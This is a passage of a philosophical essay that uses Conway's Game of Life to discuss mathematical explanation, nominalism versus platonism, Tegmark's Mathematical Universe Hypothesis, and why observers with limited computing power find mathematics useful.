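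Other patterns limit how old the board can be. Köynnös, or "vine", is another repeating pattern whose only predecessor is itself. Each of its live cells has three live neighbours, and each dead cell has four. If someone changes one cell, the disturbance spreads left and right by one column per tick and never disappears. Suppose we let it spread for 28 ticks and then cut out a large enough patch around it. Going backwards, the disturbance must narrow by at least one column on each side per tick, so 28 ticks earlier it can be at most one column wide. One tick before that, the köynnös would have to be undisturbed, and undisturbed köynnös never produces a disturbance. The patch therefore has a predecessor 28 ticks back but none 29 ticks back, so an observer that finds it can conclude that its board is at most 28 ticks old.

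The same method works for any number of ticks. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that has a predecessor one tick back but none two ticks back, and nobody found one until 2016.

These inferences require the observer to know the rule and to be right that nothing outside the board intervenes. If a technician had switched on the right cells yesterday, the patch would look the same. The observer would also have to inspect several hundred cells without damaging them, which is hard when its only probes are gliders. If these conditions are met, the observer can use a theorem about Life to learn things about the distant past that it could not learn from memory or records.

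### What makes an explanation mathematical

Almost everyone agrees that mathematics is useful for describing causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of explaining why Halley's comet takes 75 years to complete its orbit. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics can also explain events without relying on causes. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange 2013) argues that it can.

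His simplest example is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Another concerns the Prussian city of Königsberg, where nobody managed a walk that crossed each of the seven bridges exactly once. A walker has to leave a piece of land as often as she enters it, unless she starts or ends there, so such a walk is possible only if at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces in Königsberg had an odd number, one with five bridges and the others with three each.

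Lange accepts that these explanations can cite causes. Having 23 strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, because with 24 she would have succeeded. The explanation is distinctive because it shows that her failure was necessary in a stronger sense than causal laws could make it. She would have failed even if the forces of nature had been different.

The examples also depend on facts that are not mathematical, such as the fact that strawberries don't multiply while someone is handing them out. Lange treats such facts as assumptions built into the question. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through a walk, the walk would not have counted as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges. Similarly, if a stray glider wrecked the parity machine's circuits and caused the machine to print "odd", it would no longer be a machine that computes *N*(*N* + 1), so its output would not contradict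 the theorem.

It is less clear that the observer's failure to build an orphan has this kind of explanation, because the failure depends on the rule. If the rule left every cell unchanged, every pattern would be its own predecessor, so there would be no orphans. On Lange's account, the explanatory facts must either be more necessary than ordinary causal laws or belong to the arrangement the question is about. Someone outside the board who asks about Life takes the rule for granted, since a different rule would make it a different game. To an observer inside, the rule is the causal law of its world. The same proof could therefore count as a mathematical explanation for the person outside and a causal one for the observer inside.

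The counting argument is a better candidate because it requires only that a cell's next state depends on its immediate neighbourhood and that some pair of different blocks always has the same effect. Any rule on a square grid that meets these conditions has orphans.

Lange discusses a similar case in physics. A pendulum that hangs from another pendulum has at least four positions in which both can stay at rest. We can show this by calculating the forces, or by noting that two angles determine the position of the whole system, so the possible positions form a surface shaped like a doughnut. The system's energy, plotted over such a surface, must have at least one highest point, one lowest point and two saddle points, and the pendulums can rest at each. This second explanation also applies to double pendulums with uneven weights or added springs, so it explains why two very different double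 pendulums both have at least four resting positions. That would look like a coincidence if we only calculated the forces in each. Moore's theorem likewise gives a shared explanation for orphans in Life and in other automata.

No comparable explanation is known for why Eker's pattern is an orphan. A search eliminated all its possible predecessors, using every detail of the rule. Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that the set of orphans is coNP-complete. This implies that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some orphans have no reasonably short proof that they are orphans. So mathematics explains why there are orphans much better than it explains why a given pattern is one.

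Carl Craver and Mark Povich have objected that Lange's account also admits explanations in which the explaining fact and the explained fact are swapped. Povich (2020), in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, calls these "reversals". Suppose a mother did share 23 strawberries equally among her children. Arithmetic then implies that she does not have three children, but it doesn't explain why she doesn't. Lange replies that a genuine explanation relies on facts that define the task or arrangement, and a reversal does not.

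The kynnös patch is a harder case for this reply. Given the rule, the patch's presence at tick 1,000 implies that it was there at tick zero. Its later presence is excellent evidence of its earlier presence, but nobody would say the patch was there at the start because it was there later. The obvious reason is that earlier states of the board produce later ones. If that is right, showing that something had to be so is not always enough to explain it, and at least some explanations depend on causes for their direction.

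### From explanations to mathematical objects

Lange leaves aside the question of whether mathematical objects exist. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, uses explanations of this kind to argue that they do. He starts from Quine and Putnam's indispensability argument. One weakness of that argument is that scientists also rely on things that they know don't exist, such as frictionless slopes. Joseph Melia, a nominalist, and Mark Colyvan, a platonist, agreed that it matters what the mathematics is used for. This led to the "enhanced" indispensability argument:

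1. We should believe in anything that is indispensable to the explanations in our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects are indispensable to some of those explanations.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

To support the second premise, Baker describes North American cicadas that live underground as larvae for 13 or 17 years before emerging as adults. Biologists wondered why both periods are prime. One answer is that cicadas do better if they rarely emerge at the same time as predators or other subspecies with their own cycles. Two cycles coincide at intervals equal to the lowest common multiple of their lengths. A cicada with a 12-year cycle could meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, but one with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. A prime period shares no factor with any shorter period except 1, so evolution tends to favour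 primes. If other biological constraints limit a species' cycle to between 14 and 18 years, the most likely result is 17.

Lange regards this as an ordinary causal explanation because it relies on natural selection. He thinks the mathematics explains only a narrower fact, that prime cycles tend to reduce encounters with other periodic species.

Life provides examples of the narrower fact without any natural selection. Suppose a gun fires a glider past a sensor every 30 ticks, and the sensor and the gun start in step. A sensor that opens every 45 ticks detects a glider every 90 ticks, while one that opens every 31 ticks detects one only every 930 ticks.

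This example avoids two difficulties with the cicada example. First, 13 and 17 appear in the cicada explanation only because we measure time in years. Baker answers that years matter to living things because of the seasons, but Life needs no such defence because its rule works in ticks. Second, a nominalist may refuse to accept a mathematical fact, such as the primeness of a period, as the thing to explain. In the Life example, the thing to explain is the physical fact that a sensor seldom meets a glider.

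### What if arithmetic had been different?

A common way to test an explanation is to ask what would have happened if the explaining fact had been different. For a mathematical fact, this means supposing something impossible, which the standard theory of counterfactuals doesn't handle usefully. In "How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" (2017), Baron, Colyvan and Ripley therefore use a method that allows informative answers. They change one piece of arithmetic, adjust the rest of mathematics as little as they can, and hold fixed how physical structures match mathematical ones. For example, if 13 had had 2 and 6 as factors, a 13-year cycle would have coincided more often with shorter cycles, and cicadas would not have evolved it. On this approach, mathematics makes a difference to the physical world without causing anything in it.

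Suppose that 6 × 7 had been 43. The parity machine's output for *N* = 6 would then depend on what we hold fixed. If we keep the match between its output and the arithmetic, it would have printed "odd". If we keep the cells' actual states, it would have printed "even" as usual. For the machine to print "odd" from the same initial state, some cell would have to take a different state from the one it actually takes under the rule.

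A defender of the method could answer that the supposition also changes what follows from the rule, so the cells could obey the rule perfectly and still produce "odd". This answer applies the method consistently, but the output now depends on a different kind of fact, namely what follows from the rule. A nominalist can say that the mathematics was only ever about what follows from the rule.

### The nominalist's reply

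A nominalist can accept every proof in this section. The theorem about Eker's pattern, for example, is a claim about cells: whichever of the 2¹⁴⁰ possible arrangements came before, at least one of the 96 cells in the rectangle would have come out differently. Like the rule itself, this claim could in principle be stated without referring to numbers, though the statement would be extremely long. If good mathematics is conservative, as Field held, the numbers only shorten the proof.

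Nominalists also argue that numbers often serve only as labels for physical facts. If an explanation mentions that two objects are two metres apart, the distance matters, and the number 2 only indicates which distance it is. Melia defends a general view of this kind, that we can use mathematics to describe the world without believing that mathematical objects exist. As Baker reports, Chris Daly and Simon Langford apply the idea to cicadas. On their account, evolution explains why the life cycle has a certain duration, and number theory may only index durations.

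Juha Saatsi suggests using sticks instead of number theory. One could lay 13-unit sticks end to end beside a row of 14-unit sticks, see where the two rows first line up, and repeat this with other lengths. Saatsi adds that biologists only need to explain why the periods are 13 and 17 years, not why they are prime.

Baker replies that biologists were puzzled because both periods were prime. He also objects that the alternatives don't generalise. A demonstration with sticks for 13 and another for 17 would not predict anything about species with cycles in a different range. And if each subspecies has a separate history, it becomes a coincidence that both periods are prime.

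We can test this objection by looking inside the parity machine. Suppose it works in binary. The last digit of *N* + 1 is always the opposite of the last digit of *N*, and the last digit of their product is 1 only if both digits are 1. In terms of gliders, the machine combines a signal with its own negation through an AND gate, so it never emits the glider that means "odd". This explanation covers every *N* but describes only gliders and gates, so an explanation can be general without mentioning numbers.

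A machine with a different design would need a different explanation. Such a machine could represent *N* by a row of *N* blocks and lay out a rectangle of *N* rows with *N* + 1 blocks in each. Any such rectangle splits into two identical staircases, so if the machine removes blocks two at a time, none is left over. A platonist will ask why both machines always give the same answer, and reply that both compute *N*(*N* + 1), which is even. The nominalist can agree, and add that "computes *N*(*N* + 1)" describes a structure that the two machines share. This seems a fair answer. The shared description clearly helps explain why the machines agree, but that does not show that there is an additional object for it to describe.

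The counting proof is more troublesome for the nominalist. A version without numbers would have to deal with each pattern separately, and the number of patterns has more than 10¹⁸ digits. Nobody will ever write that proof out, so the nominalist has to say that the rule entails the conclusion whether or not anyone derives it. But logicians usually define entailment in terms of possible proofs or of models, and an unwritten proof is as abstract as a number. Field avoids this problem by treating logical possibility as basic. On his view, the rule entails that a pattern never forms if the rule could not hold while the pattern formed. This fits well with Lange's account, in which the explanation comes from necessity and not from objects.

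The Life cases are stronger evidence against the causal theory of explanation than against nominalism. The counting proof explains why every automaton of a certain kind has orphans without describing causes. A platonist and a nominalist can both give this explanation, and they will make the same predictions about what the observer can build and what it will find.

They still differ over what makes such claims true, and another result sharpens the difference. Salo and Törmä proved that no general method can decide whether a board that repeats a finite block forever has a predecessor. If it has none, a search will eventually find an orphan in it. Suppose a computer could list true axioms that prove a predecessor exists in every case where one does. It could then search for orphans and for proofs at the same time and would always reach an answer, which contradicts the result. So whatever true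 axioms the observer adopts, as long as a computer could list them, some repeating board has a predecessor even though the axioms don't prove it.

The nominalist therefore can't say that "the rule permits this" means only "our axioms prove that the rule permits this". Any such list of axioms leaves some facts about what could have come before an infinite board unproved. A platonist will say that these facts are about infinite configurations, which exist as mathematical objects even if no physical board ever has that form. A nominalist who follows Field will say that they are facts about what is possible and don't require mathematical objects to exist. The observer could not tell which view is right by looking at its board.

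## The view that the world is itself a mathematical structure

In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) proposes the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. Platonists and nominalists disagree about whether mathematical objects exist, but most of them agree that such objects would be separate from the board, which Tegmark denies. If he is right, an observer in Life that discovers the rule has learned what its world is, as well as how to describe it.

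### From an independent reality to a mathematical structure

Tegmark starts from an assumption that many physicists accept, that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. As numbered steps, his argument runs:

1. A complete description of that reality must make sense to any intelligent being, including aliens and computers that share none of our concepts.
2. So it can't rely on words such as "particle" or "observation", which people understand through human experience. Tegmark calls such words "baggage".
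3. Without baggage, a description can only list entities, under labels that mean nothing in themselves, and state the relations between them.
4. Entities with relations between them are a mathematical structure.
5. If the world and a structure correspond exactly, they are the same thing.
6. So the world is a mathematical structure.

To illustrate step 3, he takes two elements, 0 and 1, and a form of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Someone else might call the elements "even" and "odd" and say that odd plus odd is even. The two addition tables match entry by entry, so they describe the same structure.

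We can do the same to Life's rule by swapping the words "live" and "dead". The rule now says that a live cell dies if it has exactly five live neighbours, that a dead cell stays dead if it has five or six, and that every other cell is live at the next tick. The relations between cells haven't changed, although this sounds like a different game.

Stripping the baggage from a statement can remove most of what people mean by it. "God created Adam and Eve" becomes a set of three elements and a relation that holds between the first and each of the others. This structure includes nothing about omnipotence unless further entities and relations encode it. Tegmark uses this example against critics who think that any story would count as a structure.

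Tegmark's argument that all structures exist starts from John Wheeler's question of why our universe has these equations and not others. If only some structures existed physically, nothing would explain why those did and the rest didn't. Tegmark avoids this problem by treating physical and mathematical existence as the same thing. On his view, every possible Life board exists just as our universe does. Stephen Hawking had asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Tegmark thinks nothing has to, because the structure already is a universe.

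### The view from outside and the view from within

A mathematician studying a structure has a bird's view of it, from outside, while an observer living in it has a frog's view, from within. The structure includes all of history, so nothing moves when seen from outside. In Tegmark's example of a world of particles under Newtonian gravity, a particle that the frog sees moving at constant speed looks to the bird like a straight strand of uncooked spaghetti, and a pair of orbiting particles looks like two intertwined strands. The frog is itself a thick bundle of strands, and their complicated weave corresponds to storing and processing information. Tegmark calls the frog a "self-aware substructure", which experiences the sequence of perceptions along its bundle as the passage of time.

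In Life, the bird's view is a stack of boards with the earliest at the bottom. A block is an upright column in this stack, and a glider is a slanting one. The rule that generates the stack is easy to write down, but working out what the stack is like for a creature inside it is much harder. Tegmark considers this one of the most important problems in theoretical physics and offers only possible first steps towards a solution. One is to find the structure's symmetries, the rearrangements of its elements that leave every relation unchanged. Life's rule stays the same if we shift the grid, turn it by a right angle or reflect it, so an observer would find that the rule is the same everywhere, with no difference between left and right, although most initial states lack these symmetries.

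The structure that the observer inhabits could be a single history, with its own initial state, or the set of all histories that the rule allows. Tegmark treats equations without initial conditions as a structure that contains all their solutions, each in effect a parallel universe. If the observer's world is the whole set, the rule specifies it completely, and the initial state only specifies where in the set the observer lives. If its world is one history, an observer that knows only the rule still doesn't know which structure it is in.

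### A creature in Life and a creature in a second Life

McKenzie (2016), in *Some remarks on the mathematical structure of the multiverse*, uses Life to make it easier to believe that a piece of mathematics could be aware of itself. He writes the game as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every grid position at every height in a stack of layers. The function is the same whether or not a person treats height as time and watches the layers one after another on a screen.

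On this board he places a creature called Ant-1, which contains a universal Turing machine. Ant-1 sends out gliders as a kind of radar and builds a model of its surroundings, which can include an incomplete model of Ant-1 itself. Nearby, a second universal machine, about 1,500 cells wide, runs another game of Life containing a similar creature, Ant-2. Someone watching the screen can see Ant-1, the second machine and the gliders moving inside that machine, but not Ant-2, because it exists only in the machine's program and data.

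Each ant knows that it contains a computer and concludes, like Descartes, that it exists. McKenzie imagines Ant-1 being smug about its existence because Ant-2 is "just" a mathematical structure. But Ant-1 is a mathematical structure too, because the game on our screen corresponds exactly to the unchanging stack.

The example gives Ant-1 no good reason to rank itself above Ant-2, but it doesn't show that either would exist without a computer. Ant-2 depends on gliders on Ant-1's board, and Ant-1 depends on the electronics in our world, so a critic can say the ants are equals because a physical machine runs both.

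McKenzie's later paper, *Reality and super-reality*, argues that a creature in the Game of Life is distinct from the computer running it. A robot switched off in a laboratory and restarted later could tell from the clock on the wall that time had passed, but a creature in a paused game of Life would notice nothing, because its whole universe would have paused. Two computers can also run the same board, just as two computers can draw the same sphere. McKenzie therefore places a creature's awareness in the pattern and not in the running program.

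### Does a simulation need to be run?

Tegmark argues that a computer could store a universe's history instead of calculating it step by step, and the inhabitants would feel no difference. Because physical laws compress the data so well, a complete description might fit on a memory stick. He thinks it would be absurd for the reality of that universe to depend on whether the stick exists.

The computer scientist John Regehr, in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, approaches the same conclusion through a series of faster and faster programs for Life:

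- The simplest program applies the rule to every cell at every tick.
- A better one skips large empty regions. The results are the same, so no inhabitant could notice.
- Hashlife stores the way square blocks of cells evolve, and uses this to move parts of the board many ticks ahead without computing the ticks in between. Different parts of the board can be at different times.
- If a board provably winds down to a known final state, a program could replace the initial state with the final one and stop.

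Regehr thinks the last two programs differ only in degree, so he concludes that either Hashlife already fails to give the inhabitants experiences, or nobody needs to run the simulation at all for them to have experiences. He considers several responses, including that self-awareness is a confused idea or that it requires souls, and prefers Tegmark's.

One of his readers replied that a simulation covers only the events that someone could read off from it, and that jumping to the final state gives no information about what happened on the way. This criterion is reasonable, because Hashlife must compute how a small block evolves before it can reuse the result, whereas a program that jumps to the end may never compute any of an inhabitant's thoughts.

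A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The mathematical universe*, argues that a simulated world does not need a computer to run it. Suppose a machine is simulating our universe. If someone turned it off for a billion years and then restarted it, we would notice nothing. If a million identical machines ran the same program, we would not feel a million times as real. According to the post, nothing would change for us even if the only machine stayed off. On this view, running the program only reveals facts that are true anyway, including what the simulated people think and feel, just as 2 + 2 is 4 whether or not anybody adds the numbers. The post concludes that existence is "what mathematical possibility feels like from the inside".

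Scott Alexander (2025), in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, restates the idea with Life as his main example. If computers can be conscious, a pattern in Life can be too, and anyone who ran the right board would give that pattern experiences. On Tegmark's view, the pattern has them even if nobody builds the computer. Alexander also applies this to the initial state. If a person runs a board, that person's choice explains how it begins, but a board that nobody runs is one mathematical object among all the others and needs no cause. This answers a question that *A Philosophical Tautology* left open when it exempted explanations of the rule and the initial state. On this view, every initial state exists, and the observer is on a board that began with this one.

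These arguments infer what does happen from what would happen. The rule determines what a creature would feel if there were a board with a certain initial state. Chemistry similarly determines how hot a pile of wood would become if someone lit it, but an unlit pile gives off no heat. Concluding that the possible creature actually feels anything requires assuming that merely possible boards are as real as any other, which is the hypothesis in question. Counting down from a million machines to none doesn't justify the inference. Even if the creature feels the same with one machine as with a million, it doesn't follow that it would feel the same with none.

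According to the LessWrong post, some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a simulated being could never feel real. The post's response is that a conclusion can be strange without being inconsistent. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis but gives no reason to believe it.

The hypothesis does change how we should describe an observer made of mega-cells, which may know only its own coarse board and not the finer one underneath. For Tegmark, the coarse board is a structure that exists with or without the finer one, so the observer has correctly identified a world that it is part of. The LessWrong author therefore compares running a simulation to looking through a window rather than building the house. But if someone changed the simulated cells from outside the simulation, both boards would belong to one larger structure, and the observer's rule would describe only part of it.

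### How the hypothesis answers the charge of idleness

*A Philosophical Tautology* relies on comparing the board with and without a mathematical universe around it. Tegmark would reject the comparison because, if the board is a mathematical structure, removing all the mathematics would remove the board too. The rule would then describe relations within the structure, and cells would affect one another through those relations. The structure would not have to act on the cells from outside.

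The view also partly answers Benacerraf's question about how anyone could know about mathematical objects. An observer can learn about the structure it lives in because other parts of that structure affect it. Tegmark adds that the view would explain why mathematics is so useful in physics. Our theories work because they are simple structures that approximate parts of a more complex one, a case of "mathematics approximating mathematics".

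This answer covers only the observer's own structure. Tegmark counts two structures as separate universes when no relation links an element of one to an element of the other, so nothing in other structures can affect the observer. Whether those structures change what the observer should expect to see is disputed. If they don't, they make no more difference to it than numbers do on the platonist's view. Benacerraf's question still applies in full to the observer's thoughts about any structure it doesn't inhabit.

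### Does a complete description amount to identity?

Step 5 has attracted the most direct criticism. In *Our Mathematical Universe?*, a review of Tegmark's book of that name, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2014) says that "mathematical structure" has two meanings. A pure structure consists of objects about which we assume only that they obey certain rules. An applied structure assigns physical quantities, such as mass or velocity, to physical things. Butterfield is willing to accept that nature is an applied structure, and he also believes, reluctantly, that all pure structures exist. But he denies that nature is therefore one of the pure structures. He compares that inference to arguing that because Elizabeth is going to the ball, and we need the ball to play cricket, Elizabeth is going to what we need.

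In his view, the world instantiates a pure structure but is not identical to one. His family is an instance of "being more than two in number", but it is not that property. A pattern in Life can likewise have many instances, such as stones on a squared board or pixels on a computer screen. If the stones and the pixels were both identical to the pattern, they would be identical to each other, which they aren't.

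Tegmark can answer this as he answered a similar objection in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005), a three-way debate between physicists. Piet Hut argued there that "the world is made of math" is a category mistake, because a particular chair exists and differs from a chair in general, but nobody has ever come across a particular triangle in that sense. Tegmark replied that the entire universe is one structure, which includes all particular objects. His claim that a world is identical to a mathematical structure applies only to whole worlds. The stones have weights and positions in a room, and these relations are missing from Life, so the stones belong to a larger structure than the one they depict.

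It is still possible that a whole world merely instantiates its structure. Tegmark says that the world would then need properties beyond the ones the structure captures, and that these would by definition have no observable effects. Butterfield is willing to accept something like this, and defends quidditism, the doctrine that a physical property has a nature beyond the part it plays in the laws. In a Life world with nothing outside it, a quidditist would say that being live has some nature that no inhabitant could discover, while Tegmark would say that being live is nothing more than its place in the rule. Life is a favourable example for Tegmark because Conway defined it entirely by relations, whereas we have not been given a similar definition of our own universe.

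Wright and Hale's reply to Field, that denying an idle hypothesis is as idle as asserting it, also applies here. Tegmark can therefore appeal to simplicity but not to evidence.

The physicist Gil Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, argues that identical mathematics can describe different physics. For example, a weight on an ideal spring moves differently from one on a spring whose pull is not proportional to its stretch. Yet with suitable coordinates *P* and *Q*, the same equations describe both weights: *P* stays constant and *Q* = *t* + *Q*₀. The difference reappears only when we specify how *P* and *Q* relate to the weights' positions.

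Tegmark could answer that a complete description would include that relation. In Life, a row of three cells and the six-cell pattern called the toad both alternate between two shapes. The description "a system that alternates between two states" fits both, but their relations to the grid distinguish them. Jannes's example therefore shows that an incomplete description can leave out some of the physics. It also shows how much Tegmark has to recover from relations alone.

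Jannes makes a better point about the starting assumption. People readily accept an external reality because they mean the observable one, which "can be kicked, and can kick back", not an abstract structure whose observable content is treated as baggage. He also notes that other animals manage only basic counting, and takes this as evidence that advanced mathematics is partly a human construction. This argument is much weaker, since other animals' inability to do algebra shows little about what algebra depends on. Jannes says that none of his arguments is conclusive alone.

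Much of this dispute concerns what the word "exists" adds to a complete description. Imagine two Game of Life boards that match cell for cell, of which only one physically exists. The creatures on both make the same claims to be real, so these claims can't show which board a creature is on. Tegmark infers that there is no difference between the boards. *A Philosophical Tautology* uses a similar principle to reach the opposite result. It rejects the mathematical universe because it changes nothing that anyone observes, while Tegmark rejects physical existence as an extra ingredient for the same reason. The principle therefore can't decide between the two views. A critic of Tegmark can also object that a board that doesn't exist has no creatures on it to make claims, so comparing the boards already assumes that the merely possible one is real.

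### Why only computable structures

Gödel proved in his incompleteness theorem that a consistent list of axioms leaves some statements undecided if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could produce it. In the debate with Hut and colleagues, Mark Alford argued that this ruins Tegmark's project, because formal systems can't capture all the mathematical truths that are supposed to be "out there". Tegmark answered that perhaps only fully decidable structures physically exist.

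Tegmark later proposed the Computable Universe Hypothesis, which says that programs that always halt can compute all the relations that define our world's structure. Such a program can check whether *n* is prime. To check whether there are two primes larger than *n* that differ by 2, the obvious program searches through the numbers in order, and it would run forever if there were no such pair. Gödel's and Turing's results imply that some relations cannot be computed by any program that always halts. Tegmark suspects that structures with such relations are not properly defined.

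The restriction to computable structures also avoids the paradoxes that arise from sets of all sets. Each computable structure has a finite description, but the collection of all of them is not itself a computable structure, so it is not a member of itself. A serious drawback is that nearly all successful physical theories use real numbers, and no finite description captures all the digits of a typical real number. The restriction also seems to bring back the division between structures that the hypothesis was meant to remove. Tegmark guesses that the excluded structures don't exist in any sense. McKenzie doubts that Tegmark can avoid Gödel's incompleteness theorems even with the restriction, because the rules of quantum mechanics themselves rely on arithmetic.

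Life's rule is computable, since a program can find a cell's state at tick *t* from just the initial state of the square that extends *t* cells from it in every direction. But the hypothesis also requires the initial state to be computable. An infinite grid has uncountably many possible initial states, and there are only countably many programs, so the hypothesis excludes almost all of these states.

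Full decidability is a stricter requirement than having defining relations that halting programs can compute. A board with a computable initial state could run every program in turn and build a distinctive marker for each one that halts. No general method could determine which markers will ever appear, so the board meets the weaker requirement but isn't fully decidable. An observer with an endless board and a universal computer could therefore exist under the weaker version of Tegmark's restriction but not under the stricter one. Tegmark notes that our universe appears to lack the unlimited memory and time that universal computation needs.

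In the 2005 debate, Tegmark added that observers in a fully decidable world could still think about undecidable mathematics, just as finite computers can prove theorems of Peano arithmetic. The Life observer could therefore still prove theorems about uncountable sets. But no computable structure has uncountably many elements, so if the restricted hypothesis is true, these theorems describe nothing on the board or in any other world. To explain why the observer would find them useful, Tegmark would need the kind of account that nominalists give of all mathematics.

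## The view that mathematics is a tool of observers with limited computing power

One can explain why an observer finds mathematics useful without deciding whether mathematical objects exist. An observer on a Life board has too little time and memory to compute its world cell by cell, but it can still predict a good deal by describing the board in terms of objects, numbers and laws that do not appear in the rule. On this view, abstract structures are useful because they let the observer make such predictions with the time and memory it has.

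The shortage of computing power is worse for an observer inside the board than for one at a computer screen, because the inside observer's computer runs on the same cells and ticks as the things it predicts. An observer that used Myreen and Carneiro's mega-cells to look 4,000 ticks ahead would get its answer after about 140 million ticks. A better machine would be faster, but its forecast would be useful only if it arrived before the event.

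### The cost of predicting a glider

Suppose the observer sees a glider and wants to know where it will be in 4,000 ticks. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square, and at the next tick its live cells can only be in that square or the ring of cells around it. The observer can therefore apply the rule to a 5-by-5 window that moves with the glider, which takes 25 × 4,000 = 100,000 cell updates. But if the observer knows that a glider regains its shape every four ticks, one cell lower and one to the right, they can divide 4,000 by 4 to find that it will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 to the right. For 4 million ticks, the first method takes 100 million updates, while the second still takes one division.

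The division gives the wrong answer if anything hits the glider, such as an eater in its path. The window method has the same weakness, because it treats everything outside the window as dead. To be certain, the observer has to check the initial state of every cell that could affect the final window. Influences travel at most one cell per tick, so these cells form a square of about 64 million cells, extending 4,000 cells from the window in every direction. Working forward from that square takes 5² + 7² + … + 8,003² updates, about 85 billion. If the glider is the only thing alive in the square at the start, the observer can skip these updates and divide.

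The physicist Stephen Blundell gives a larger example in *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016). A spaceship called the Canada goose also moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so it needs 4 × 10¹² ticks to cross a board of 10¹² by 10¹² cells. Storing a single state of that board takes 10²⁴ bits, more than all the computers on Earth could hold when Blundell wrote. The shortcut fails if even one cell is removed from the goose at the start, because the goose then explodes soon after take-off.

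Collisions are harder to predict. In Blundell's examples, two colliding spaceships can leave two gliders, nothing, or an oscillator called a pulsar, depending on small differences in the starting arrangement. An observer can follow the spaceships as objects until they meet, compute the collision cell by cell, and then go back to following objects. If it records the outcome, it has to do the cell-by-cell computation only once for each kind of collision.

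### Dennett's test for a real pattern

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used Life to defend the view that patterns like the glider are real because they support good predictions. This view is milder than what some people would say, which is that the glider is only a convenient way to talk about cells. Dennett started with pictures made of dots, and his eventual subject was whether people really have beliefs.

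Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Sending one dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, the picture shows five black squares, and a much shorter message can describe it. If random noise changes some of the dots, the sender can describe the squares and list the exceptions. With enough noise, the list becomes so long that the message is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

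People often accept errors in exchange for a simpler description. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a noisy pattern. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but must calculate much more. Both can get rich, so Dennett counts both patterns as real. Engineers make the same trade as Jones when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

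In Life, nothing moves at the level of cells. At the level of gliders and eaters, objects persist and travel, and generalisations about them need a qualification such as "provided nothing encroaches". Dennett then imagines a universal Turing machine in Life that plays chess against itself. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would have about 10¹³ cells, which at one millimetre per cell would need a screen three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. Someone who guessed that it was a computer could predict its symbols and machine states. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could look for White's best move instead of computing a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. This prediction could fail if the program played badly or if stray debris broke the machine.

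Dennett's test measures the length of a description, and by that measure the rule is already hard to improve on. A glider travelling for 4,000 ticks crosses a square of about 1,000 by 1,000 cells, so a bit map of its full history takes about four billion bits. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbours, and the starting window takes 25 more. With a short program to apply the rule, these 43 bits reproduce the whole history. "A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks" is not much shorter, if it is shorter at all, but it takes less work to use. The glider passes Dennett's test because its description is also shorter than the bit map. Explaining why an observer that knew the rule would also want the glider requires considering time, which the test doesn't measure.

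Another difficulty is that data contain too many patterns. McAllister, a philosopher of science, asks how anyone could tell which of them are evidence of something in the world. Dennett accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter condition, that a short program must be able to compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in the physical system. The mega-cells meet this condition because a program can read the simulated board by checking the same cell in each of them. A chess game "found" in random debris by assigning a move to each clump does not, because the program would need a long list of arbitrary assignments.

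### From blocks to whole numbers

An observer could find a use for counting wherever its world contains objects that last and stay separate. Blocks are good candidates. If two blocks have at least two empty rows or columns between them, no cell touches both, and each survives as if it were alone. At closer range the outcome depends on their positions:

```
 aligned        offset by one row
# # . # #          # # . . .
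# # . # #          # # . # #
. . . . .          . . . # #
```

The aligned pair never changes. In the offset pair, the top and bottom cells of the middle column each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. A tick later, the blocks start to break up.

Suppose a region of 100 by 100 cells contains twelve well-separated blocks and nothing else. Its bit map takes 10,000 bits. A list of the blocks' positions takes 12 × 14 = 168 bits, plus a description of a block. If the observer cares only how many blocks there are, it needs four bits, and it treats about 10³⁹ different arrangements as the same. It can count five blocks in one region and seven in the next, and predict that a region containing both will hold twelve. The same prediction works for any other objects that last and stay apart, so it is worth remembering that 5 + 7 = 12 without reference to blocks.

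Arithmetic takes less computation than recognizing where it applies. The forum post *Recognizing Numbers* contrasts a problem in which people eat two of five apples with the sum 5 − 1 − 1. A program for the sum is much easier to write, because a program for the apple problem must also recognize that numbers apply. In the Life example, the observer must look for a block surrounded by twelve dead cells at each of about 9,400 positions, so it checks about 150,000 cells before it can add anything.

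Some empiricists conclude that arithmetic is generalised observation. One apple and another make two apples, one orange and another make two oranges, and "1 + 1 = 2" covers all such cases. On this account, arithmetic seems certain because it applies only to things and processes that behave like addition, and the only uncertainty is whether a particular case qualifies. The offset blocks don't qualify because they don't stay separate, so they don't refute arithmetic.

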